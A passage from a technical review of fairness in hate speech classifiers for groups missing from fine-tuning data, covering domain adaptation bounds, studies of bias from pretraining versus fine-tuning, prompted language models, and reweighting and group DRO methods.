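The sampling term, 4√[(2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m], can be worse still. Here m is the number of unlabelled texts from each distribution, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family H is. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory with Amazon product reviews and linear classifiers over 1,600 words and word pairs, for which D is 1,601. With 6,000 reviews from each distribution and a δ of 0.05, the term is about 9, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 98 million reviews from each. Neural networks are far more flexible than these linear classifiers. The researchers left the term out of their calculations and acknowledged that they had far too little data to get meaningful numbers from the full theory.

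The divergence was still useful for ranking. Classifiers did worse on clothing reviews when much of their training text came from product types easier to tell apart from clothing. A developer could rank unseen groups the same way to decide which groups' comments to label first, although product types are only loosely analogous to demographic groups.

Estimating the last quantity, λ, requires correct labels for the new text. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough of these labels would not need to adapt a classifier from other data. They treated λ as negligible for reviews because words of praise mean much the same for any product. For hate speech, λ is small only if one classifier can learn the stereotypes about every group, and a developer can't check that without those labels.

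Shrinking the divergence doesn't necessarily help. Adversarial alignment trains a network to represent source and target data similarly. According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), earlier researchers found that the best joint error on features from one such network was much higher than on features from an ordinary pretrained image network. Alignment had reduced the divergence term but raised the joint error term. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also warns that a smaller divergence may not be enough when no classifier does well on both kinds of data.

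### A bound on the gap between groups

Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, adapted the theorem to fairness. Their starting point is a classifier with similar false positive rates for two groups, such as men and women. They ask how far apart its rates can be for a different pair, such as white and non-white people. Write Δ_S for the gap between the first pair's false positive rates and Δ_T for the gap between the second pair's. Their Theorem 1 gives:

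Δ_T(h) ≤ Δ_S(h) + ½ d(S₀, T₀) + ½ d(S₁, T₁) + λ₀ + λ₁ + sampling term

In hate speech detection, the first pair might be Muslims and Jewish people, and the second disabled people and older people. S₀ and S₁ would then be harmless comments about Muslims and Jewish people, respectively, and T₀ and T₁ harmless comments about disabled people and older people. Each group counts equally, however few comments there are about it, whereas in the standard bound a small group's comments can differ greatly from the source text and barely affect the overall divergence.

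The two λ terms, defined as before but on harmless comments only, drop out. A classifier that flags nothing makes no mistakes on harmless comments, so the best joint error is zero. Suppose the source gap is 0.05 and the divergences are 0.4 and 0.6. Even without the sampling term, the bound is:

0.05 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.55

A classifier could wrongly flag 5% of harmless comments about older people and 60% of those about disabled people and still satisfy the bound. These divergences are also low. At a divergence of 0.4, even the best classifier for telling the two kinds of text apart errs on about 40% of each, only slightly better than guessing. If it erred on 5% of each, each half-divergence would be 0.90 and the bound would be 1.85, but the gap can't exceed 1.

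Comparing the new group with a seen one would tighten the bound. If the first pair is women and Muslims and the second is women and disabled people, the comments about women are the same in both, so their divergence is zero. If the divergence between the comments about Muslims and those about disabled people is 0.6, the bound falls to 0.35.

A small gap, like a small equality difference, does not mean few errors. A classifier that flags nothing has no gap in false positive rates, but it misses every attack. Schumann and colleagues also prove a stricter version of the bound, which limits the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. This version adds two divergences for the hateful comments, and the λ terms no longer drop out, because a classifier that flags nothing is wrong about every hateful comment. A classifier that flags 90% of all comments at random would still have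 no gap in either rate, since it treats every group the same.

The data requirements are also heavier than for the standard bound. The divergences compare only harmless comments, so estimating them requires labeled comments about the new group.

#### Training for a smaller gap

Schumann and colleagues turned the theorem into a training objective with three parts. The first is the ordinary task loss. The second penalises the network if harmless source examples from the two groups are easy to tell apart, which reduces Δ_S. The third does the same for source and target examples, which reduces the divergences. In their experiments they applied the penalties to the network's predictions instead of its internal representation because this made training more stable.

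The first test of the theory used artificial points in a plane, 900 from a majority and 100 from a minority. When the minority's harmless points lay in the same place in both distributions, fairness carried over well. When the minority's harmless and positive points swapped places, the false positive rate was close to 0% for the majority and close to 100% for the minority.

The other experiments used two tables of personal data, not text. Adult has census records for predicting income, and COMPAS has records of criminal defendants for predicting reoffending. The results below are gaps in false positive rates between the new attribute's groups, with 50 examples from each group.

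| Data | From → to | Penalty on old attribute | Penalty on new attribute | Both | Both, plus transfer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gender → race | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Adult | Race → gender | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| COMPAS | Gender → race | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Race → gender | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The full method had the smallest gap in 13 of 16 comparisons, across sample sizes from 50 to 1,000. Each method's gap is the smallest it reached on the new attribute, apparently as the researchers varied the strength of the penalties, so these results resemble the oracle results described earlier. The full method also needs labelled examples from the new groups, which would make them seen groups. Only the first column of results avoids such examples in its fairness penalty. Even there, no group was really missing, because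 the data on men and women already included people of every race in the table.

### A bound on the error itself

Rosenfeld and Garg limit the error on the new data directly, using only unlabelled examples of it. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the source data and disagree with it as often as possible on the new data. If even the critic finds little room to disagree, then any simple rule that fits the source labels would imply a low error on the new data. The bound is:

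ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + (disagreement on T − disagreement on S) + sampling term

For example, a classifier might mislabel 8% of comments about seen groups. Its critic disagrees with it on 3% of those comments and on 30% of comments about disabled people. The first two terms of the bound are then 0.08 and 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, which add up to 0.35. With 1,000 comments of each kind and a 1% chance that the bound fails, the sampling term is 0.11, so the error on comments about disabled people is at most 46%.

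This holds only if the correct labels don't increase disagreement more than the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg tested the assumption on 11 image datasets, including four from BREEDS, which leaves whole subpopulations out of training. With ordinary training, the version of the bound that gave the critic only the classifier's output scores held in 98.9% of cases and was off by an average of 15 percentage points. Four methods that estimate the error without a guarantee put it at or above its true value in 12% to 30% of cases. The bound held in 75% of cases for adversarially aligned networks, because alignment suppresses the differences the critic relies on.

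In a binary task like hate speech detection, if the critic is given the network's full representation and that representation separates comments about disabled people from the rest, the critic can give all those comments whichever label contradicts the classifier more often. It then disagrees with the classifier on at least half of them, and the bound rises above 50%. A critic given only one output score can do little more than move the threshold, so it may be unable to reproduce the correct labels for coded abuse. The method does not appear to have been tested on demographic groups in text.

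Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in how the critic learns. It optimises a smooth substitute because it can't maximise disagreement directly, and they proved that even perfectly optimising the substitute may not maximise disagreement. When it doesn't, the bound is too low. With their replacement substitute, the critic found larger disagreement in almost 80% of the image tests. The flaw may matter less for a classifier with two labels, where the original substitute reduces to the ordinary training loss with the label flipped.

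### When only part of the distribution changes

Three papers from 2026 obtain stronger results by assuming that some part of the distribution stays fixed.

#### The share of hateful comments

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, let the share of positive labels change by a different amount in each group. In hate speech detection, this would happen if attacks on one group became more common after a news event. They assume that the texts themselves stay the same once the label and the group are fixed:

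P_use(text | label, group) = P_train(text | label, group)

A fixed classifier then produces the same distribution of scores for hateful comments about a group as before, and likewise for harmless ones, so its false positive and false negative rates for the group don't change. If it satisfied *equalized odds*, which requires these rates to be equal across groups, before the shift, it still does afterward. The shift generally does break *demographic parity*, which requires the classifier to flag the same share of every group's comments, and *predictive parity*, which requires equal precision across groups.

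Even when a classifier's error rates stay fixed, the share of comments it flags and the accuracy of those flags depend on how many comments are hateful. In the invented example, the classifier's false positive rate on disabled people was 12% and its false negative rate was 40%. When half of the comments are hateful, it flags 36% of them, and about 83% of those flags are correct. When 5% are hateful, it flags 14%, and about 21% of those flags are correct. In a simulation by Asiaee and Aryan, the gap in error rates stayed near 0.03 as the shares of positive labels shifted, while the gap in flagged shares grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. They also ran experiments on tables of personal data, but not on text.

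If the wording changes, the equation above no longer holds, and neither does the guarantee. For example, a classifier might catch 80% of attacks on disabled people that contain slurs, but only 10% of those that merely hint that the disability is faked. If all the attacks contain slurs, its false negative rate is 20%. If half of them switch to hints, the rate rises to 55%, even though the share of hateful comments is the same.

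For an absent group, the right-hand side of the equation doesn't exist, so there are no error rates to carry over. Using a seen group's rates instead would assume that people attack both groups in the same words, but Yoder and colleagues found that many of the most typical words differ between groups.

#### Variables the model cannot observe

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, consider differences that a language model can't detect. Some lie outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Others are in the text but missing from the model's internal representation. Standard corrections give each training text a weight, P_use(text)/P_train(text), so that the training data resemble the new data. They can't correct for what the model doesn't represent, so Lin and colleagues add a margin for the worst case:

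worst-case loss = corrected loss + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The data determine σ and ν. σ reflects how poorly the representation predicts the outcome, and ν reflects how uneven the weights are. The researcher has to choose the other three factors, which describe how strong the hidden variables are. One way to choose them is to remove known information from a model and see how much difference it makes.

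In one experiment, on hate speech, they trained a linear classifier on labelled Reddit comments and tested it on comments from Gab. Training against the worst case improved performance over the standard correction when the product of the three chosen factors was small, and the gain was largest when the product was about 0.06. More pessimistic settings eventually reduced performance. They did not deliberately remove any group from the Reddit comments.

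The method assumes overlap, meaning that any text possible in use must also be possible in training. A group wholly absent from training violates this assumption, because P_train is zero for comments about it and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The calculation might not reveal the problem, since in practice it uses the model's representation instead of the full text. In a test with mathematics problems, several older models' representations of the original problems overlapped almost perfectly with those of versions that had different underlying logic. A model that represents attacks on disabled people much like attacks on immigrants could likewise make the overlap assumption appear to hold when it does not.

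#### The mix of groups

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define a fair classifier as one whose behaviour stays stable when the mix of groups changes. They assume that texts and labels within each group keep the same distribution, and only the group's share of the data, π, varies. If a classifier flags a share r₀ of comments about one group and r₁ of comments about another, the overall share it flags is:

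r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀)

If a classifier labels 80% of one group and 40% of another as positive, the overall share labeled positive falls from 80% to 40% as π, the second group's share of the population, rises from 0 to 1. The largest possible change equals the gap between the groups' rates. Demographic parity, which requires equal rates, is therefore the same condition as stability, which requires the overall share to stay constant as π changes. A similar result holds for equal rates of detecting positive cases.

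Their method combines classifiers trained on differently weighted versions of the data and keeps the overall rate close to a chosen level across a range of group shares. They tested it on Adult, COMPAS and newer census data, but not on text. In the census test, they trained on data from California and tested on 11 other states. The rate stayed closer to the chosen level than with the other methods, but still varied somewhat because the states differ in more than their racial mix. A stable rate is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a classifier can flag a steady 30% of comments and pick the wrong ones.

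Taturyan and colleagues require every group to make up at least a minimum share of the training data. To imitate a population where a group's share is π, they multiply the weight of its examples by π/p, where p is its share in training. A group that rises from 1% to 10% gets a weight of 10. An absent group has a p of zero, so it doesn't meet the minimum.

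## How much comes from the pretrained model and how much from the fine-tuning text?

If the fine-tuning text has no comments about disabled people, everything a classifier has learned about them in particular comes from pretraining. Comments about other groups can teach it what threats and insults look like, but not that people often accuse disabled people of faking their disabilities. Labelled comments about women or Muslims can correct misleading associations with those groups left over from pretraining, but there are no such comments to correct associations with disabled people. Pretraining could therefore matter more for groups missing from the fine-tuning text than for groups included in it. Researchers have tested the influence of pretraining several times, but mostly on included groups.

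### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the basic problem with a linear classifier. Suppose such a classifier adds up one weight per word, and earlier training on other data gave "wheelchair" a weight of +1.2, where positive weights point towards hate. For each fine-tuning comment, the training program changes the weights in proportion to:

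(σ(w·x) − y) × x

Here x has a 1 for each word in the comment and a 0 for every other word, w holds the weights, y is 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless, and σ turns the sum of the comment's word weights into a probability that it is hateful. If no fine-tuning comment contains "wheelchair", its entry in x is always 0, so its weight stays at +1.2 however long fine-tuning lasts. If a harmless comment contains "wheelchair" and the weights of its other words add up to −1.0, the total is 0.2 and the probability is 0.55, so the classifier flags it. Without "wheelchair", the probability would be 0.27.

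BERT's pretraining uses no hate labels, so it gives "wheelchair" a vector but no weight for hate. Fine-tuning then changes layers that all words share, so it can alter the score of a comment about wheelchair users even if "wheelchair" never occurred in the fine-tuning text. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) describes a classifier that mislabeled a text mentioning men, then labeled it correctly after extra fine-tuning on HateCheck sentences, which do not cover men. This is only one text, and the classifier's original fine-tuning data may have mentioned men.

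### Altering the model before fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether stereotypes in RoBERTa carry over to classifiers built on it. The first task was to predict a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, they compared how often the classifier was right about people whose biographies had used "she" and people whose biographies had used "he". The second task was to find toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each of 50 identity terms, they compared the false positive rate on comments containing the term with the overall rate.

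They also measured bias in the pretrained model itself. For occupations, they compared the probabilities it assigned to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "he is a surgeon". For identity terms, they had it predict the last word of sentences about, for example, gay people, and scored how negative its 20 most likely words were.

They then fine-tuned again with one change at a time. Before fine-tuning, they replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, added random noise to the word vectors, or applied SentDebias, which estimates the direction in the vectors that corresponds to gender and subtracts it. In other runs, they changed the fine-tuning data instead. The table shows the correlation between the new and original patterns of bias across occupations or terms, where 1 means the patterns are identical.

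| Change | Biographies | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise in word vectors | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise in word vectors | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias at 50 times its usual strength | 0.96 | – |
| Equal numbers of "she" and "he" biographies in each occupation | 0.94 | – |
| Toxic comments with identity terms deleted | – | 0.99 |
| All comments with identity terms deleted | – | 0.93 |
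| All comments with identity terms deleted, no pretraining | – | 0.09 |

SentDebias reduced the bias in the pretrained model but hardly changed the classifier. The classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often if their biographies had used "he". A model with no pretraining showed nearly the same pattern, though its accuracy was 80% instead of 86%, so the fine-tuning data must have been enough to produce it.

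The toxicity results are less clear. Without pretraining, accuracy fell from 94% to 67%, and the errors of a classifier that poor are weak evidence about the errors of a good one. The typical bias shrank a little when the researchers removed pretraining or added noise, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not.

#### What the regression can attribute

Steed and colleagues used a regression to separate the two sources:

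log(classifier's bias) = β₀ + β₁ × (bias in the pretrained model) + β₂ × (bias in the fine-tuning data) + controls

Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data explain most of the classifiers' bias. For biographies, they measured bias in the data as the share of an occupation's biographies that use "she". When this share was 10 percentage points higher, the classifier's accuracy on "she" biographies relative to "he" biographies was 6.5% higher. A large change in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. For toxicity, they measured bias in the data as the share of a term's mentions that are toxic. When this share was 10 points higher, the false positive rate was 6.3% higher, compared with 3.7% for a rise of one standard deviation in the pretrained model's negativity.

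The fine-tuning data explained more of the variation for biographies than for toxicity. For biographies, the pretrained model's bias alone explained 3% of the variation between occupations in the unmodified model, and adding the fine-tuning data raised this to 50%. For toxicity, the same step raised the figure from 7% to 29%, so most of the variation remained unexplained. The estimated effect of the pretrained model's negativity also stayed at 0.57 after that step, which suggests that it contributes something the fine-tuning data do not account for.

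The regression cannot be applied to an unseen group, because if a term never occurs in the fine-tuning comments, the share of its mentions that are toxic is undefined (0/0). When the researchers added this share, the number of observations fell from 350 to 315, probably because of undefined shares. The drop would correspond to 5 of the 50 terms.

The results also show the limits of using regression to find causes. The share of "she" biographies predicted the classifier's bias well, yet equalising the pronouns barely changed the pattern. Steed and colleagues suggest that resampling changes how often a word occurs but not the sentences it occurs in. Pretraining and fine-tuning texts also reflect the same culture, so a pretrained model may already have an association that the developer removes from the fine-tuning text.

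#### When every mention disappears

The last two rows of the table come closest to testing a group missing from the fine-tuning text. When Steed and colleagues deleted every fine-tuning comment containing an identity term, the pretrained model still had its highest false positive rates on mostly the same terms. Without pretraining, the pattern disappeared. They report that their classifier labels the single word "gay" as toxic, and suggest that RoBERTa learned the association from insults on the web.

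Removing pretraining left much of the pattern in place for terms that appeared in the fine-tuning text, but removed it entirely for terms that did not. The second result fits the argument about unseen groups and is unsurprising, because without pretraining a word that never occurs in fine-tuning has a random vector.

However, fine-tuning may also have contributed to the bias. The researchers deleted only 50 specific terms, so slurs or misspellings for gay people may have remained in the toxic comments. The model could have learned to associate those words with toxicity during fine-tuning, then extended that association to "gay" because the pretrained model treated the words as similar. In that case, the error would depend on both stages and could not be split into a percentage for each. The correlation of 0.93 also describes which terms had the highest rates, but not how high those rates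 were. The experiment measured only false positives, so it does not show how pretraining affects missed attacks against absent groups.

Some of the pattern in errors on unseen groups does not need pretraining, since Yoder and colleagues found a similar one with logistic regression.

### Removing bias in an earlier round of fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that reducing bias early can help later. They fine-tuned RoBERTa in two rounds. In the first, on one hate speech dataset, they penalised the model for relying on group names such as "Muslim":

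loss = classification loss + α × Σ φ(name, text)²

Here φ is the change in the model's prediction when the name is removed from the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model without the penalty on a different dataset. One dataset came from the social network Gab and the other from the forum Stormfront.

The table gives the false positive rates on 25,000 harmless sentences from *The New York Times*, each mentioning one of 25 group names.

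| Final dataset | One round, no penalty | Two rounds, no penalty | Two rounds, penalty in the first | One round, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 27.9% | 33.3% | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| Stormfront | 26.9% | 23.0% | 18.8% | 16.3% |

The penalty in the first round lowered false positives by 4 to 9 points compared with two ordinary rounds. The Stormfront result is more reliable, because repeated runs of those two versions differed by only about 1 point, while the Gab runs varied much more. A penalty in the final round worked even better.

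The benefit did not hold in every setup. When the researchers tried to reduce bias against African American English and bias against group names in the same first round, the false positive rate on the news sentences rose from 24.7% to between 32% and 34% for the model fine-tuned last on Gab. Reducing both biases together did work with a different pair of first-round datasets.

These findings are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues because the two studies intervened at different stages. SentDebias changes a model before it has learned to classify toxicity, so the model can relearn the association from the fine-tuning examples. The penalty acts while the model is learning to recognise hate, so the model enters the second round already able to do much of the task without relying on group names. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues found that the names had little influence throughout the second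 round. Steed and colleagues also read this work as support for their view that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues did not hold any group out of their datasets, so their study does not show whether a penalty on "Muslim" and "Jewish" also protects "Sikh". A developer could apply the penalty to the names of groups that have no labelled comments in the second round, but those groups are not unseen if the first round contains labelled comments about them.

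Comparisons between existing pretrained models have given mixed results. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, found that political leanings in pretrained models carried over into hate speech predictions. *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (2023) tested whether offensive stereotyping in pretrained models correlated with their performance after fine-tuning on several hate speech datasets, and describes the results as inconclusive. The correlation was positive mainly when the hate in a dataset targeted the groups whose stereotypes the researchers had measured. Neither study separates out the groups missing from the fine-tuning text.

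### Two experiments with images

Salman and colleagues left men out of the fine-tuning data entirely, but they worked with photographs of faces rather than text. They first trained a model to label faces as old or young, on images in which old men and young women were over-represented. They then fine-tuned it on women only, half of them old and half young. The final model was still more likely to label men as old, whether they retrained only the last layer or the whole network.

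That fine-tuning set contained no men, so the experiment shows that a model can keep a bias about a group that fine-tuning never covers. The setup also made the bias easy to inherit, because the researchers had deliberately strengthened the link between age and gender and used the same two labels in pretraining and fine-tuning. A comparable bias in text would have to act through associations between words.

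Examples of the affected group make a large difference. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, which also used images, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained a model to tell men from women, then fine-tuned it to recognise 11 attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, it was more biased than models with other pretraining on only 4 of the 11 attributes. The difference disappeared at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags.

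Small changes to the mix of images could also correct an inherited bias. In another test on eye bags, women made up 20% of the people who had them, and the gap in false positive rates between women and men was 46 points. Raising women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of performance, and raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points with a small loss.

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the more pessimistic findings of Salman and colleagues to the freezing of some layers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the bias about men persisted even when every layer could change. A more likely explanation for that result is that the women-only set had no men, whereas Wang and Russakovsky had images of both men and women to rebalance. A developer who has no comments about disabled people therefore cannot rebalance the data as they did.

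### Model size, amount of data and chance

A larger pretrained model might know more about unseen groups, or might have absorbed more prejudice about them. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 14 models with 12 million to 400 million weights on Civil Comments and HateXplain. They measured unfairness by comparing texts that mention religion, race or gender with texts that do not, using the difference in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever was larger.

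Larger models were slightly fairer. The correlation between size and unfairness was −0.36 on Civil Comments and −0.19 on HateXplain. Squaring these figures shows that size accounts for about 13% and 4% of the variation in unfairness. Unfairness also varied widely with the random seed. On HateXplain, runs of DeBERTa-large that differed only in their seed had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 to 0.80, but their unfairness on religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

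Religion, race and gender all occur in both datasets, so these results are for seen groups. Chance may matter even more for unseen groups, because a classifier can fit the fine-tuning text well and still misclassify text about them. Researchers who compare two pretrained models on an unseen group with one fine-tuning run each could easily mistake a lucky random seed for better pretraining.

When Baldini and colleagues enlarged the whole fine-tuning dataset without adding new groups, fairness on Civil Comments generally kept improving after accuracy had levelled off. On the much smaller HateXplain, fairness went up and down. *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (2021) found that the amount of text about each group only partly explains the differences in performance. Its BERT classifier did better on text about South Asian and Arab people than on text about immigrants and women,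 although the training data contained far more about immigrants and women. Pretraining could explain some of this, but so could easier or more uniform wording.

In *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned somewhat larger models, with 125 million to 1.5 billion weights, to detect biased text and name the category it targets. The fine-tuning data covered all nine categories, which included religion, disability and age. The false negative rate on the worst category was 49 points higher than on the best for the smaller version of RoBERTa, and 31 points higher for the larger version. When the researchers gave extra weight to rare categories, the gap was 19 points for both versions, so the composition of the fine-tuning data mattered more than model size.

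### Do prompted models avoid the problem?

Someone building a classifier can also skip fine-tuning and give a large language model written instructions, called a prompt. If the prompt has no labelled examples for any group, the model relies on its pretraining and any general training its developer added. This avoids errors caused by a skewed set of hate speech examples, but it also means there are no labelled examples to correct misleading associations from pretraining.

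Majumdar and colleagues compared both approaches on text from 12 datasets. The table shows error rates for separating biased from unbiased text, followed by the largest gap between any two of the nine categories, in percentage points.

| Model | Method | False positive rate | False negative rate | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompt, no examples | 52.7% | 15.3% | 31.2 | 43.3 |
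| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompt, ten examples | 55.7% | 4.6% | 17.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Prompt, no examples | 68.7% | 13.6% | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Prompt, ten examples | 55.2% | 7.5% | 10.8 | 19.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 22.1% | 9.7% | 2.9 | 30.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned, rare categories weighted | 32.5% | 3.3% | 5.2 | 19.2 |

Fine-tuning clearly reduced false positives and the gaps in them, but it had no such advantage for false negatives. With ten examples, Qwen had a smaller gap in false negatives than RoBERTa without weighting, and about the same gap as RoBERTa with weighting.

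Part of the difference in false positives comes from the task. The datasets include sentences that merely match a gender with an occupation, and a model needs examples to learn which of these count as biased. On one such dataset, Llama-3.1-70B prompted with ten examples had an F1 of 42, compared with 92 for DeBERTa-v2-XL, a fine-tuned model with under 2 billion weights. On hate speech, the prompted model, which is from 2024, was about as accurate as the one fine-tuned on the same datasets. Llama scored 91.5 on HateXplain and 82.2 on ToxiGen, and DeBERTa scored 91.2 and 82.8.

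Only the rows with no examples resemble classifying text about an unseen group. The ten examples were those most similar to the text being classified, so a text about disability would often have come with labelled examples about disability. Adding them cut Llama's gap in false negatives from 43 to 27 points. The gaps with no examples may partly reflect how hard each category is, so they don't directly measure what pretraining contributes.

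Newer prompted models are more even across groups, at least on simple sentences. But the 2026 test that swapped group names in HateCheck templates still found clear differences between its four models, so prompting does not guarantee equal treatment.

Two papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that prompting solves the wider problem of unfamiliar data. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites an evaluation on 16 text classification datasets in which fine-tuned BERT-type models beat prompted ones on most tasks. It also cites an evaluation that found large inconsistencies between moderation systems based on language models. Edman and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which prompting was not consistently better. Those studies used older models, and they compare overall performance, not errors on groups absent from fine-tuning.

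Fine-tuning a large model can also make it worse in some languages. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) compares open language models on Southeast Asian languages before and after fine-tuning on hate speech from social media. Precision rose for every model, which indicates fewer false positives, but performance fell in Malay, Thai and Indonesian. The fine-tuning data included Indonesian tweets, so missing text can't be the whole reason for the drops.

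#### Stereotypes that survive the prompt

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a model's bias survives prompting. They gave four open models with 7 to 70 billion weights sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation for "he" than for "she". They did this first using the probabilities the model assigned to each continuation, then with a multiple-choice prompt.

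The two sets of biases correlated at 0.94 or higher. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher for Llama 3 8B, the model tested, when the prompt's examples varied in content and in number, up to 100. In a question-answering test on other characteristics, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

Prompting can reduce bias even when these correlations are high. For Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt lowered the average bias from 22% to 10%, while the same occupations remained the most stereotyped. A high correlation is also less surprising here than it would be after fine-tuning, because both measurements used the same weights and sentences.

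This difference in method explains most of the apparent conflict with Steed and colleagues. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples changes the weights and can overwrite an association about a group that appears in them, whereas a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. An unseen group lies somewhere between these cases, since fine-tuning changes the network but provides no examples of that group.

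Sivakumar and colleagues compared two models before and after instruction tuning, the general fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The patterns of occupational bias before and after tuning correlated at 0.98 or higher, and the average size of the bias fell only from 41% to 34% for Mistral 7B and from 31% to 29% for Falcon 40B. Extensive fine-tuning for another purpose therefore left these associations largely intact. This makes it plausible that a hate speech classifier keeps its pretrained associations about a group its fine-tuning text leaves out, but doesn't establish it, because the instruction data presumably mentioned both men and women and the task was to resolve pronouns.

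## Do methods that balance the seen groups help unseen ones?

Many training methods are designed to even out a classifier's errors across the groups in its fine-tuning text. They could also help groups missing from that text, since some errors on an unseen group come from imbalances between the seen ones. The largest test of this idea used only images and found no benefit.

The invented example shows how balancing could help. In it, the classifier's starting probability that a comment about disabled people was hateful was 80%, 30% or 17%, depending on which seen group it treated them like. The 80% and 17% starting points each led to an error. If the developer balances the text so that 30% of the comments about every seen group are hateful, the starting probability is 30% whichever group the classifier treats disabled people like, and it labels both of the earlier example comments correctly.

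Balancing the seen groups removes, at best, one of several causes of error on unseen groups. The fine-tuning text still lacks the words that people use only against disabled people, and the model keeps its associations from pretraining.

The methods differ in what they change and in what the developer must know about groups:

| Method | Change to training | Knowledge of groups required |
|---|---|---|
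| Reweighting and resampling | Some comments count more or appear more often | The group each comment is about |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | The group with the highest loss gets the most weight | The group each comment is about |
| Just Train Twice | Comments that a first classifier got wrong count more | None |
| Invariant risk minimisation | A penalty applies to features whose link with the label varies | Parts of the data in which a group's link with the label differs |
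| Swapping identity terms | Copies of comments name a different group | A list of terms to swap |
| Removing group information | The network's representation reveals less about the group | Group labels for some texts, or a description of each group |

### Weighting the comments

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, gave each training comment this weight:

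w = Q(label) / P(label | group)

Training multiplies each comment's loss by a weight, Q(label) / P(label | group). P(label | group) is the share of comments about the group that have the label, and Q(label) is the share the developer wants, which here is the label's share in the whole dataset. In the invented example, a hateful comment about Muslims gets a weight of 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, and a harmless one gets 0.70/0.20, or 3.5. The 1,600 hateful comments then count as 600 and the 400 harmless ones as 1,400, so 30% of the weighted total is hateful. Resampling has much the same effect, but it changes how often each comment is drawn instead of its weight.

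Zhang and colleagues proved that the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on an unbiased dataset. The proof assumes that the biased dataset was selected from the unbiased one, and that a comment's chance of selection depends only on its label and group. The second assumption would fail if the hateful comments about Muslims came mostly from one forum with its own slang.

They tested the weights on three datasets, including Civil Comments, and measured errors with template sentences about 50 identity groups. On Civil Comments, the equality difference fell from 0.062 to 0.002 for false positives, but only from 0.066 to 0.051 for false negatives, and that smaller drop could be chance. AUC on ordinary comments dropped slightly, from 0.928 to 0.922. On comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, the weights worked about as well as adding 4,620 labelled comments to balance the identity terms.

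Zhang and colleagues used small neural networks with pretrained word vectors, not pretrained language models. Their weights weakened the link between identity terms and toxicity, which supports the first half of the argument for balancing. They did not leave any group out, so they did not test whether the weights also help a group with no comments of its own.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all comments, so a large group has more influence than a small one. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst-served group:

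minimise over θ: max over g of E[loss(θ) | group = g]

θ stands for the network's weights. In the usual procedure, the program keeps a multiplier for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high, so training concentrates on the group with the highest current loss.

This objective limits the average loss when the mix of seen groups changes. If the average losses on comments about women, Muslims and Jewish people are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average on any mixture of those comments is at most 0.5. Comments about disabled people are not such a mixture, since they contain words and stereotypes found in none of the three sets, so the guarantee does not cover them, however low the worst loss on the seen groups is.

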